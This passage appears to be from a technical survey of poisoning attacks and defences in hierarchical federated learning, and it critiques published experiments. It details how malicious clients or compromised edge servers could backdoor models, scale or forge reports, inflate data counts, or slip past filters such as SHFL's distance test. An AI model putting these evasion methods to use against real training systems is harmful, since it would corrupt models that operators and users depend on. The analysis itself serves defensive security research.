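Random label flipping had little effect on any of the federated systems. On handwritten digits, ten attackers raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Alqattan and colleagues (2024) partly credit random client selection, which makes attackers less likely to take part, but they describe an experiment in which the same clients participate throughout training. A simpler explanation is that random labels are spread across many wrong answers, so the correct labels from the other 90 clients outweigh them.

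In the sign-flipping attack, malicious clients reversed the sign of every model parameter before uploading. This had little effect in the hierarchies, but ten attackers seriously damaged the flat system. The hierarchies also did better than the flat system when every attacker was in range of two edge servers.

The backdoor attacks hardly changed ordinary accuracy, as an attacker would want. Their success rate rose with the number of attackers. The centrally trained model was the most vulnerable, followed by the four-level, three-level and flat federated systems.

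The backdoor ranking may have nothing to do with the number of levels. For every cloud round, clients uploaded once in the flat system, twice in the three-level system and six times in the four-level system. The deeper systems therefore trained for much longer:

| | Flat | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level averaging rounds | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Passes over each client's data, digits and clothing | 20 | 40 | 120 |
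| Passes over each client's data, CIFAR-10 | 120 | 240 | 720 |
| Total shift from one attacker, without correction | 0.2b | 0.4b | 1.2b |

The last row uses the formula above with N = 100 and gives the same ranking as the experiment. A flat system with 120 rounds would also reach 1.2b, so nobody can separate the effect of depth from the effect of extra training without such a system for comparison. Alqattan (2025), whose thesis *Security of Distributed and Federated Deep Learning Systems* includes these experiments, notes that more frequent aggregation speeds up convergence but also amplifies targeted attacks.

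Extra training may also explain why the hierarchies coped better with sign flipping. If ten of 100 clients send −w instead of w, the average is 0.8w with or without edge servers, but the hierarchies have more training by honest clients to repair the damage. The attack is also fairly mild, since multiplying all the weights in a network by the same positive number often has little effect on which class scores highest. Resistance to sign flipping is therefore weak evidence of resistance to carefully designed model poisoning.

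Alqattan, Sun and colleagues also trained the models to resist altered inputs, which an attacker can use after training without poisoning anything. Across six such attacks on handwritten digits, the average error was 4.0% in the flat system, 6.7% with three levels and 2.0% with four. On the other two datasets, the error fell with each added level. The four-level system had the lowest error on all three datasets, but it had also trained the longest.

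Few other experiments examine attacks on hierarchies, and they cover different settings. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn to recognise attacks on networks of connected devices. Label flipping can be more useful to an attacker in these systems than random errors are in digit recognition, because consistently labelling hostile traffic as harmless could help an intruder avoid detection.

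### Attackers in overlapping coverage

In the 2024 experiments, backdoors were even more successful when all the malicious clients were in an area covered by two edge servers. One possible reason is double counting. In the averaging algorithm in Alqattan's thesis, each edge server weights its clients by their data, and the cloud server weights each edge server by all the data in its coverage area. A client that takes part at two servers therefore counts twice. If ten of 100 clients are in range of two servers and all ten are malicious, their weight is 20/110, or 18%, instead of 10%.

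Overlap can also let a few attackers in a shared area outnumber the honest clients in both groups, because each edge server has only about five clients. The experiment does not separate this effect from double counting.

Operators can avoid counting a shared client twice by splitting its weight, as in *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking*. An attacker in the shared area then shifts each of two edge models by half as much, and its effect on the global model is about the same as if it belonged to a single group.

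Honest shared clients can spread an attack even when their weight is split. In the earlier example of two groups of four with a shared ninth client, if an attack has moved one edge model by d, the honest shared client moves the other edge model by about 0.056d in the next edge round, before the cloud server has averaged anything.

Mladenovic (2024), in *Robustness Against Untargeted Attacks of Multi-Server Federated Learning for Image Classification*, tested a design in which three edge servers train without a cloud server and rely entirely on clients in range of more than one server to carry information between them. The FedMes method gives a client double weight if two servers can reach it and triple weight if three can. Each of those servers applies the extra weight, so a client in range of all three has nine times the total influence of a client in range of one.

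Two of the 20 participating clients were malicious. One was always in range of two servers. The other was in range of either one server or all three, and moving it to the fullest overlap raised the attackers' combined weight from 7% to 18%. Average accuracy over three runs was:

| Data and network | No attack | Second attacker in range of one server | Second attacker in range of three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
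| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 50.9% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 52.6% | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 82.6% | 35.5% | 23.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-11 | 81.9% | 14.8% | 16.0% |

The move clearly mattered in only one of the four cases. In most of the others, accuracy was already close to the 10% expected from random guessing, so a stronger attack could do little more damage.

These losses are far larger than those from random label flipping, even though the data were IID and only 10% of the clients were malicious. Mladenovic used the Min-Max attack, which searches for a harmful update whose distance from every honest update is at most the largest distance between any two honest updates. The attackers therefore need to know the honest updates sent to their servers, which is a strong assumption. The small effects that Alqattan, Sun and colleagues found for untargeted attacks may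 be due more to the attacks they chose than to the hierarchy.

### When depth hides the attackers

An operator might hope to find attackers by comparing the edge servers' models. Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*, developed a score for this that combines four measures of how two models differ:

- the angle between their parameter vectors
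- the straight-line distance between them
- their lack of correlation
- the divergence between their values, treated like probability distributions

The score is the root mean square of the four measures, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The paper argues that an attacker could make an update look normal on one measure but would find it harder to do so on all four.

The version of the study in Alqattan's thesis used 100 clients and 20 edge servers in four regions, with extremely non-IID data. Half of the clients were malicious in one test, and half of the edge servers were malicious in another. In a regional attack, all the edge servers in two regions were compromised or had compromised clients, and the other two regions were honest. In a distributed attack, the four regions had five, three, two and no affected edge servers.

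The average difference between edge models was lower under attack than in honest training, because the malicious updates pushed the models in a common direction. An operator who treats agreement between models as a sign that no attack is under way would therefore be misled. In a three-level hierarchy under a regional attack, edge models within malicious regions differed more than those within honest regions when the attack used backdoors or sign flipping, but less when it used random label flipping.

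Alqattan then used the scores from the first round to divide the edge servers into two clusters. A silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. It is close to 1 for distinct clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Across the datasets and attacks, the scores were:

| | No attack | Regional attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 0.36–0.55 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
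| Four levels | 0.57–0.60 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.56–0.74 |

With three levels, both kinds of attack produced clearly separated clusters. With four levels and a distributed attack, many scores were about the same as in honest training, and some malicious edge servers were in the same cluster as honest ones. The clustering method always returns two clusters, even if every server is honest, so the operator of a four-level system cannot tell from a score of 0.6 whether an attack is under way.

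The extra layer probably hides attackers the same way a contaminated edge model does. Within each cloud round, edge servers in a region repeatedly restart from a shared regional average. If some of those servers are malicious, averaging passes part of their shift to the honest servers and part of the honest training to the malicious ones. Even without an attack, edge models in the four-level system were more alike within regions than between them.

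Alqattan and colleagues (2025) also list non-IID data among the factors that make detection harder. This is plausible, but the thesis tested only one degree of non-IID data, so it does not show how much difference non-IID data makes. The attackers also never adapted to avoid detection, and a system in which half the participants are malicious is an extreme case.

### How realistic the attacks are

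Researchers disagree about how much of this would work outside a simulation. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, examined poisoning in production systems and criticised attack research for giving attackers unrealistic control over clients. In response, Mladenovic limited attackers to 10% of participating clients. Alqattan, Sun and colleagues consider the small effect of random label flipping consistent with the 2022 paper.

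In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about flat federated learning. Many studies assume a fixed number of attackers in every round, but real servers choose clients at random. Suppose a server picks ten of 100 clients per round. The researchers calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round, or 69 if the server never picks the same client twice in one round. The server has a 0.001% chance of picking a particular client five rounds in a row.

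Chen and colleagues retested six backdoor attacks under what they consider practical conditions. The server chose clients at random, 1% to 10% of them were malicious, and clients had different data, devices and connections. Attackers could not enlarge their updates. Chen and colleagues also averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training, because the rate in the final round can be high by chance.

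Attacks that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions were much less reliable under less ideal ones. On the tabular dataset Texas100, one attack remained effective while three others had little success. On Purchase100, also tabular, one attack worked well when attackers made up a certain share of clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share, so an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and text. Backdoors therefore remain a threat under these conditions, but their success varies more across datasets than earlier tests suggested.

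Few platforms are prepared for even these weaker attacks. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, and only three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum.

The argument about random selection is weaker for a hierarchy with small groups. In a system like Google's, which chooses about 500 phones per round, an attacker with five of 10 million phones would have one selected about once every 4,000 rounds, and the keyboard model needed only 3,000 rounds of training. But if the same five phones are among the 20 clients of one base station, and all 20 train in every edge round, the attacker controls a quarter of that group every time.

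An edge server could also choose clients at random, but this would not reduce an attacker's average weight. If it picks 10 of its 20 clients, each client takes part half as often but has twice the weight when it does. Random selection still makes attacks less regular, which gives honest training more time to undo the effects of one malicious upload before the next.

Attackers can also choose where to connect. Fang, Cao and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over existing devices or add fake ones. In a hierarchy, the attacker could place them all within range of the same base station. Ten malicious phones among 1,000 make up 1% of the system, at the low end of the range that Chen and colleagues consider realistic. If all ten connect to a base station with 20 clients, they make up half of its group.

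## Compromised edge servers

An attacker who takes over an edge server controls the average of its clients' updates and can report any result for the whole group. A malicious client can only influence that average through its own update, because another machine computes it. Any filter against poisoned clients is also useless if it runs on the compromised server.

### Powers that a client does not have

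Suppose 50 clients with equal amounts of data report to five edge servers, ten to each. Each edge model then makes up 20% of the cloud average. An attacker who controls one edge server can discard its clients' work and report a model w* instead. If the other four groups return the global model unchanged, this moves the global model 20% of the way to w* in one cloud round and 89% of the way in ten.

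The attacker can also move the global model to w* in one round by multiplying the difference between w* and the current model by five. Adding b to the report moves the global model by b/5, and a plain average puts no limit on b. A single client would need a factor of 50. Although the edge server's factor is a tenth of the client's, with IID data its forged model stands out about a third as much as the client's update would, because averaging also brings honest edge models closer together.

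The 20% share assumes that the edge server reports its data count honestly. If one of five equal edge servers claims c times its real total, its weight becomes c/(c + 4), which is 71% for c = 10. A client that inflates its count in the same way has to claim an implausible amount of data for one device, but an edge server can spread the excess over invented clients with ordinary amounts of data. The cloud server can't detect this unless clients also register with it directly.

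An edge server can also favour or drop real clients. If it gives all the weight to one accomplice, that client's share of the global average rises from 2% to 20%. Dropping clients is less visible because the gaps look like ordinary dropouts. If two clients in a group hold most of the examples of a rare class, leaving them out weakens the model on that class. The reported model is still an average of honest updates, so it may not look unusual.

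Clients also receive the global model through their edge server, which can send them a false one. An attacker who controls the server could use this to give the group's users a backdoored model while the global model stays clean, or to poison the global model through honest clients. If the edge server shifts the model at the start of a cloud round and 90% of the shift survives each edge round, about 35% remains after ten edge rounds. The clients' uploads are real and the edge server can average them correctly, so recomputing the average would not reveal the attack. An auditor would also have to check which model the clients started from.

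Finally, the edge server can read its clients' individual updates if nothing protects them. *Framework for Secure and Private Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2023) warns that malicious aggregators can infer clients' data from such updates. Frequent edge averaging gives a malicious server more updates to analyze. In Liu and colleagues' photograph experiments, it more than tripled the number of uploads per client. Each upload also covered only five local steps instead of 50, which makes it closer to a raw gradient and probably more revealing.

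### Comparison with a compromised server in flat learning

| | One client | One of five edge servers | The server in flat learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the average | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| Scaling needed to replace the global model in one round | 50 | 5 | None |
| Clients whose updates it can read | Itself | 10 | 50 |
| Clients it can send a false model | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The server in flat federated learning can already do all of this to every client. The hierarchy moves the ability to read individual updates from the cloud server to the edge servers, and each edge server sees only its own group's updates, which limits a privacy breach. But if the cloud server takes a plain average, one compromised edge server can still poison the global model and set it to any value. Its influence stays within its 20% share only if the cloud server limits scaled reports and inflated data counts.

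Edge aggregation increases the number of machines worth attacking. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given server in a year, independently of the others. A flat system then has a 1% chance of a compromised server. With 50 edge servers, the chance that at least one is compromised is 39%. The expected share of clients whose updates the attacker can read is 1% in both cases, so the hierarchy replaces a rare, total privacy breach with more frequent, small ones. If the cloud server takes a plain average, one compromised edge server is enough to poison the model, so the poisoning risk rises from 1% to 39%. If edge servers are easier to break into, with a 3% chance each, the poisoning risk rises to 78%.

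The cloud server also remains a target. An attacker who controls it can still choose the global model, although it sees only group averages.

### The sign-flipping experiment

The main experiment on malicious edge servers found very little damage. Alqattan and colleagues (2024) let one, five or ten of the 20 edge servers in their 100-client system reverse the sign of every model parameter. They assumed the cloud server and the extra servers in the four-level system were secure. With three levels, the error rate on images of handwritten digits and clothing rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, it rose by 3 to 4 points with either three or four levels. The four-level system had the lower error throughout, and the paper presents the results as evidence that hierarchies are robust against attacks by servers.

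The result for ten servers is hard to reconcile with plain averaging. If ten groups report roughly w and ten report roughly −w, the average is close to zero. A network whose parameters are all zero gives every class the same score, so its error on ten classes should be about 90%. Uneven amounts of data would not reliably prevent this. The average is about 0.1w if the malicious groups hold 45% of the data and about −0.1w if they hold 55%.

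The effect of fewer malicious servers is easy to explain. One malicious server leaves 0.9w and five leave 0.5w. These effects are mild for the same reason that sign flipping by a few clients is mild.

The outcome with ten servers depends on details that the paper leaves open. It doesn't say whether a malicious server flips the signs once, before it reports to the cloud server, or after every edge round. The instructions that come with *HFL-attacks*, the code published by dalqattan, don't say either. Alqattan's thesis adds a further ambiguity, because it describes the attack in one place as flipping model parameters and in another as flipping "aggregated updates". There are at least four possible readings:

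| What the malicious servers do | What the cloud server's average comes to | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten servers flip the parameters once, before reporting | About 0 | The model guesses |
| Ten servers reverse the change since the last cloud averaging | About the old global model | Training stalls |
| Ten servers flip the parameters after each of two edge rounds | Close to an honest model | Small loss |
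| Two servers flip the parameters once, before reporting | About 0.8w | Small loss |

Under the third reading, the attack would partly undo itself. If the first edge round changes the model w by d1, the server flips the result and sends −(w + d1) to its clients. Their training then adds d2, and the second flip turns −(w + d1) + d2 into w + d1 − d2. This restores the signs of w and d1, so only the second round's change is reversed. The edge servers in this experiment ran two edge rounds before each report, in both the three-level and four-level systems, so the number of flips would always have been even.

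The fourth reading comes from the thesis, where the horizontal axis of the results figure gives the "percent" of malicious nodes. Ten percent of 20 edge servers would be two servers, but the text of both the paper and the thesis says ten. The axis label may be a careless one. The axis also includes 1%, which would be a fifth of a server, and the figure also covers client attacks, where the number and the percentage are the same because there are 100 clients.

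A later experiment in the thesis gives some support to the third reading. Alqattan compared the edge servers' models in pairs while 10 of the 20 servers were flipping signs, using the four-part difference score from the previous section. Two otherwise similar models with opposite signs would be near the maximum on two of the four measures, angle and distance, giving an overall score of about 0.7. The plotted scores go no higher than about 0.5 on any of the three datasets. The compared models therefore probably did not have opposite signs, as one would expect if each server had flipped its model twice. This isn't proof, since the comparison could have used the models before a flip. The published code saves every server's model at each cloud round, so anyone who reruns the experiment can settle the question by checking their signs.

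Alqattan's result is poor evidence that a hierarchy can withstand malicious edge servers. An attacker who wanted to do damage would flip the signs once, just before reporting, or would scale the report. The experiment also did not test most of the other things an edge server can do. Alqattan acknowledges that the attackers never adapted or colluded, and that the study did not cover attacks that delay or selectively drop updates.

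### Clients that report to several servers

Clients can guard against a compromised edge server by combining models from several servers. *Fed MS Fault Tolerant Federated Edge Learning with Multiple Byzantine Servers* assumes that edge servers are inherently unreliable. In its Fed-MS algorithm, clients upload their models to several servers, each of which computes an average. Each client then uses a trimmed-mean filter to combine the models it receives and continues training from the result. The paper proves that training converges as long as Byzantine servers are a minority.

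A client that receives models from three servers can tolerate one malicious server by taking the median of each parameter. To tolerate f malicious servers this way, it needs models from at least 2f + 1 servers. With only two, it can tell that they disagree but not which one is wrong.

If each client sends a separate copy of its model to r servers, uploads increase by a factor of r. In the example with 50 clients, a 23.4 MB model and ten edge rounds per cloud round, setting r = 3 increases traffic on the near link from 11.7 GB to 35.1 GB. Using the energy figures of Liu and colleagues, each client would use 515 joules per cloud round instead of 185. Fed-MS includes a sparse uploading strategy to reduce uploads. Each client could save traffic by uploading to only one randomly chosen server per round. The servers would then average models from different sets of clients, so even honest servers'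 models would differ more, making filtering harder.

Sending an update to several edge servers takes much less extra communication if their base stations can receive the same radio transmission, as in *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking*. But in that design, clients in range of several servers take a plain average of the models they receive and do not filter out malicious ones. Filtering would help only clients in range of at least three servers, and most clients in the paper's simulation could reach only one.

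A trimmed mean also suits Fed-MS better than it suits an ordinary hierarchy. In HierFAVG, honest edge servers train separate models between rounds of cloud averaging, and these models are expected to differ when the data is non-IID. A trimmed mean would therefore discard some honest training along with the attack.

The moment after cloud averaging is an exception, because all edge servers should then be passing on exactly the same global model. A client can check this by downloading the model once and asking two other servers for its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature from the cloud server would let the client check the model using only one edge server. Neither method protects the edge models that clients receive later in the cloud round.

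To check an edge server's average, an operator could have three servers compute it for the same group. Honest servers with the same inputs should get the same answer if they add the numbers in the same order, so the clients could accept a result that two of them agree on. But a malicious client could make honest servers disagree by sending each one a different update, so the servers would first have to compare the updates they received.

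Reporting to several servers also reduces privacy. If the updates are unprotected, three servers can read each one. If each server has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker can read a given client's updates rises from 1% to about 3%.

### Comparing edge servers with each other

The cloud server receives every edge model, so it can compare them without extra traffic. The clustering test in Alqattan's thesis, described in the previous section, clearly separated sign-flipping edge servers from honest ones except in the four-level system with malicious servers spread over three regions. In that case, the silhouette score was 0.57 for handwritten digits and clothing, which was no higher than in honest training, and 0.74 for photographs.

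Even when the clusters are clear, the operator can't tell from the clustering alone which one is malicious. Exactly half of the servers in this experiment were malicious, so trusting the larger cluster wouldn't work. The operator would need other evidence, such as each cluster's accuracy on a trusted set of test examples. The method also assumes that the cloud server is honest. If it might not be, the edge servers could send their models to each other, but with five servers and a 23.4 MB model this takes 20 transfers, or 468 MB, per cloud round, compared with the 117 MB of uploads that the far link normally carries.

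Another problem is telling a malicious edge server from an honest one with malicious clients. In *Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning*, Gouge (2025) trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on the edge servers' updates to flag suspicious groups. Gouge then either scores each client by how often it appears in flagged and unflagged groups, or uses the detector's error rates to calculate the probability that the client is malicious. The operator excludes clients that look malicious. Gouge reports that, in a variety of scenarios, these methods did better than earlier defences designed for flat federated learning.

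A malicious edge server could cause this method to flag honest clients. If the server submits a bad model for every group it handles, its clients get bad scores and the operator may exclude them. Moving clients between servers would expose this. Clients that keep getting bad scores after they move are probably to blame, but if one server's clients get bad scores no matter which clients it has, the server is more likely to blame. Moving clients requires that they can connect to more than one edge server, and it changes the groups on which training depends.

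### Remote attestation and trusted hardware

The cloud server can use remote attestation to check an edge server's software instead of judging the server by its models. A security chip in the edge server hashes the program that the server loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The cloud server then compares the hash with the one it expects. The signed message is at most a few kilobytes, which is negligible next to a 23.4 MB model.

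*Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin et al., 2025) describes SHeRAA-FL, a hierarchy that uses attestation to give each client a trust score. The score is based on hashes of the client's program and dataset, its running processes and open ports, a backdoor test and the quality of a test model. Local aggregators combine the models of similar clients, and the system adapts its aggregation method to limit the influence of poisoned updates. Encrypted connections protect the models in transit.

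In tests, label flipping reduced accuracy by 5.33% with SHeRAA-FL and by as much as 99.6% with other defences. A model-cancelling attack, in which malicious clients set their parameters to zero, reduced SHeRAA-FL's accuracy by 1.13%. No backdoor attacks succeeded against SHeRAA-FL, while more than 40% succeeded against other defences. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much attestation contributed. The attacks also came from clients, and the trust scores rate clients, so the tests don't directly measure protection against a compromised aggregator.

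Attestation should nevertheless work better for edge servers than for clients. A client can pass a software check by running the correct program on poisoned data, which may be why Ariffin et al. also test the model. An edge server has no training data of its own, so if it runs the correct averaging program, its report is correct for the updates and data counts the program receives.

Even if the program on an edge server is genuine, an attacker who controls the machine's network connection can block honest clients or let in fake ones. A hash taken at start-up also can't reveal an attacker who breaks into the running program later. A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, is meant to prevent such a break-in. It could also stop the machine's owner from reading individual updates, as long as clients encrypt them for the protected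 program. The operator then has to trust the hardware maker and rely on nobody finding a way into the protected area. This may be riskier at the foot of a radio mast than in a guarded data centre, because an intruder can get at the hardware.

### Ledgers and committees

A blockchain is a record shared across many machines. Each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the operator records the hash of each global model on a blockchain, clients can detect a false model. The record alone doesn't show that an edge server averaged its clients' updates honestly, because a forged model can also have a valid entry.

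García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Federated Chain*, therefore make the machines that maintain the blockchain choose between competing models. Their design divides the clients into separate pools, each with a coordinator called a miner that does the job of an edge server. In each round:

1. Every miner fetches the current global model from the latest block and sends it to its clients.
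2. The clients train it and return their updates.
3. Each miner combines its clients' updates into a candidate model.
4. The network tests all the candidates on a public validation set and selects the most accurate.
5. The winning miner adds its model to the blockchain, and the next round starts from there.

These steps come from an earlier design, Proof of Federated Learning. García-Márquez and colleagues add robust aggregation within the pools and let the operator replace accuracy with another selection test. They found their version significantly more robust than the baseline methods in image-classification experiments with Byzantine clients and backdoor attacks.

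Selecting one candidate protects against a malicious miner in a way that averaging can't, because a scaled or sign-flipped model scores badly and isn't selected, however large its parameters are. In principle, one honest miner out of five is enough, because its candidate only has to outscore the others. But this depends on honest testing, and if the miners vote on the winner, a malicious majority can choose any candidate.

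Accuracy is also a weak test for backdoors, which leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Since the validation set is public, a malicious miner can train on it, add a backdoor and submit the highest-scoring candidate. A different selection test might catch this, but the operator would have to know roughly what to look for.

With five pools of ten clients, this protection discards the work of 40 of the 50 clients each round. When data are non-IID, a pool whose data differ from the validation set may never win, and the global model then learns nothing from its clients. If all five miners test each other's candidates, they also exchange 20 models per round, the same 468 MB as in direct cross-checking.

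An alternative that uses fewer resources is a committee of a few machines that test the edge models and vote on which to accept. García-Márquez and colleagues object that a fixed committee is a single point of failure. Drawing a new committee at random each round reduces this risk. If four of 20 edge servers are malicious, a random committee of five has a malicious majority in only 3.2% of rounds. But one such round may be enough to replace the global model, and the chance of at least one in 100 rounds is about 96%. The system therefore needs either a larger committee or a limit on how far any single round can move the model.

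## Filtering poisoned updates at two levels

A hierarchy averages client updates twice, so an operator can put a robust aggregation rule on the edge servers, the cloud server or both. The position matters a lot. With 105 clients and the median as the rule, an attacker needs 53 malicious clients to take over the global model in a flat system, and between 3 and 33 in a hierarchy.

### Three attackers or thirty-three

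Suppose 21 edge servers have five clients each, and the attacker can choose which clients to corrupt. In a flat system, the server takes the median of all 105 updates, so the attacker must corrupt a majority, or 53 clients, to control it.

If the edge servers take plain averages, one malicious client can set its group's model to any value. If the cloud server then takes the median of the 21 edge models, an attacker needs 11 of them to control the result, so 11 malicious clients are enough, one in each of 11 groups.

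If the edge servers take the median and the cloud takes a plain average, three malicious clients in the same group control that group's model and, through the average, the global model. In a system with no filter, one malicious client could do the same. If both levels use the median, the attacker needs three clients in each of 11 groups, or 33 in total.

| Edge servers | Cloud server | Malicious clients needed | Placement | Compromised edge servers needed |
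|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1 | Anywhere | 1 |
| Average | Median | 11 | One in each of 11 groups | 11 |
| Median | Average | 3 | All in one group | 1 |
| Median | Median | 33 | Three in each of 11 groups | 11 |

A filter at the edge alone is therefore barely better than none, and it does nothing against a compromised edge server. A filter in the cloud alone withstands ten compromised edge servers, but it also withstands only ten malicious clients if they are well placed. The median also weights every group equally, whatever its size, so if groups are unequal, an attacker would target the smallest ones first.

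These counts are the thresholds at which an attacker can move the model arbitrarily far, but an attacker can still do damage below them. If three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two attackers send huge values, the edge median is 1.1 instead of 1.0. If the attackers repeat this in every edge round and honest training doesn't correct it, the group's model can drift by 1.0 over ten rounds.

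### Median of means and the remedian

Averaging in groups and then taking the median of the averages is an established technique called median of means. Chen, Su and Xu applied it to flat distributed learning in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017). The server divides the machines into batches, averages the gradients in each batch and takes the geometric median of the batch averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Like the ordinary median, it fails only when at least half of its inputs are corrupt.

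Batching reduces noise. An average of five independent gradients has a fifth of the variance of one, so honest batch averages lie closer together than single gradients do. Larger batches reduce the noise further but tolerate fewer attackers. With 105 machines, batches of three tolerate 17 attackers and batches of five tolerate 10. Chen, Su and Xu assume that the attackers know every other machine's gradient and the server's random choices, so their guarantee has to hold when each attacker lands in a different batch.

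Their server chooses the batch size and computes the batch averages itself. In a hierarchy, radio coverage largely fixes the batches, and each edge server computes its own average. With 1,000 phones and 20 per base station, one malicious phone at each of 25 base stations, or 2.5% of all phones, is enough to defeat a cloud median.

Taking medians at both levels is also an old idea. The remedian, which Rousseeuw and Bassett introduced in 1990, estimates the median of a long stream of numbers without storing them all. It fills a small buffer, saves the median to a second buffer, and reuses the first. When the second buffer is full, it takes the median of those medians. Further buffers repeat the step, so four buffers of 11 numbers can process 14,641 values.

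*The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (Labo, 2024) gives a breakdown point that approaches (1/2)^k for a remedian with k levels and large buffers. This limit is 25% for two levels and 12.5% for three, and it falls towards zero as levels are added. Small groups with an odd number of clients do a little better than the limit because a majority of five is three, or 60%. In the example, the breakdown point is 3/5 × 11/21, or 31%. The 1,000 phones are already at the 25% limit, since ten phones at each of 25 base stations make 250.

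Medians also discard some of the information in honest clients' updates. For large groups of normally distributed updates, the median has π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the variance of the average. With medians at both levels, the two factors multiply to about 2.5, so the system needs about 2.5 times as many clients to match the precision of averaging.

### Attackers who cannot choose their group

An attacker who infects phones through a malicious app may be unable to choose which edge server they connect to. Suppose each client independently has a 20% chance of being malicious. Then 67% of groups of five contain at least one malicious client (1 − 0.8⁵), but only 5.8% have a malicious majority.

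Averaging at the edge is then a poor choice, because on average 14 of the 21 edge models are corrupt and the cloud median fails with a probability of 95%. With medians at the edge and an average in the cloud, the attackers win if they have a majority in any group, which happens 71% of the time. With medians at both levels, they need a majority in 11 groups, which has a probability of about five in a billion.

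With medians at both levels, the drop from 50% to 31% or 25% happens only because the attacker chooses where to place the malicious clients. If they are placed at random, the system fails half the time when 50% of clients are malicious, the same as with a flat median. That share is about 13% with a median only in the cloud and 16% with a median only at the edge.

As groups get larger, the gap widens between the share that contain an attacker and the share that are at least half malicious. If 20% of all clients are malicious and each group has 20 clients, those shares are 99% and 0.3%.

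An operator can make placement closer to random by assigning clients to groups by ID number, as NVIDIA's FLARE does, or by redrawing the groups regularly. Neither method works if the attacker can register many identities and keep only those that are placed in the group it wants.

### SHFL and its distance test

Most published filters for hierarchies are more elaborate than a median. Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *SHFL*, rank clients by how far their models are from the current global model. At each edge server, the steps are:

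1. The server measures the distance between each client's model and the global model.
2. It removes the a clients with the largest distances, where a is the operator's estimate of the number of attackers per edge server.
3. It picks clients at random from those that remain, asks them to train, and averages their models by amount of data.

If the server has ten clients, estimates that three are attackers and uses a participation rate of 30%, it removes three clients and picks three of the other seven at random. Picking at random keeps the server from always training with the clients closest to the global model.

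The cloud server then gives each edge model a score,

x_i = (D_i / smallest D) × (largest b / b_i)

where D_i is the amount of data behind the edge model and b_i is its distance from the global model. It chooses weights w_i that maximise Σ x_i log(w_i + 1), subject to a minimum weight and a fixed total. In the main tests there were ten edge servers, a minimum of 0.1 and a total of 10. Unless some weight hits the minimum, the solution is

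w_i = 2x_i / (average x) − 1

If nine edge models are equally far from the global model and the tenth is twice as far, the tenth gets the minimum weight of 0.1 and makes up 1% of the global average instead of 10%.

Tavallaie and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, ten per edge server. Five or ten malicious clients, placed at random, used projected gradient ascent: they trained to increase the error and then rescaled the result so that its size looked ordinary. In other tests, 30 or 40 clients trained on random labels. In the non-IID tests, each client had a single class. The best accuracy in 100 rounds was:

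| Data and attack | No attack, plain average | Plain average | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | SHFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID, 10 ascent | 99% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Digits, non-IID, 10 ascent | 92% | 11% | 38% | 10% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID, 10 ascent | 50% | 11% | 31% | 10% | 49% |
| Digits, non-IID, 30 random labels | 88% | 79% | 38% | 80% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, IID, 30 random labels | 52% | 49% | 31% | 48% | 41% |

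The two tests on digits with ascent attackers used a larger network than the one with random labels. SHFL ran with edge servers, and the other methods ran as flat systems. The main claim is that SHFL reduces damage to accuracy by up to 31% compared with existing methods, although several gaps in the results are larger. The table reports each method's best accuracy, which makes the weaker methods look better. With IID digits, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 14.1% in round 26, but the table lists its peak.

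The 97% figures listed for SHFL on clothing images with 30 or 40 clients using random labels look wrong, because they are nine points higher than the same network reached without any attack. They may have been copied from the digits column, which also shows 97%.

### What an attacker who knew SHFL could do

SHFL assumes the edge servers are honest, and the ascent attack was not designed to evade its distance test. Models closest to the global model pass the test, and these are the ones that have changed least, so a malicious client can pass by making small changes. If one client in a group of ten does this and the server removes three honest clients, the attacker's chance of selection rises from 30% to 43%, because the server then picks three of the remaining seven clients instead of three of ten.

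The cloud weights have the same problem, as shown in a log that Tavallaie and colleagues print to illustrate the defence. Two of the ten edge servers had selected an attacker. Equal weights would have given these two servers a combined 20% of the global average, but their share was 34% in the first round and 29% in the second. It dropped to 2% only in the third. If the edge servers had equal amounts of data, the formula implies that the poisoned edge models in the first round were about two thirds as far from the global model as the honest ones.

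A compromised edge server could exploit this. If it returns a model that has moved a tenth as far as the others, its weight rises to 91%. The honest groups share the remaining 9%, so training almost stops. Claiming ten times its real amount of data would also give the server 91%, compared with 53% under ordinary weighting. SHFL is therefore a reasonable defence against clients that send damaging models without studying the filter, but it is dangerous if an edge server might be malicious.

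### Sending clusters to the cloud

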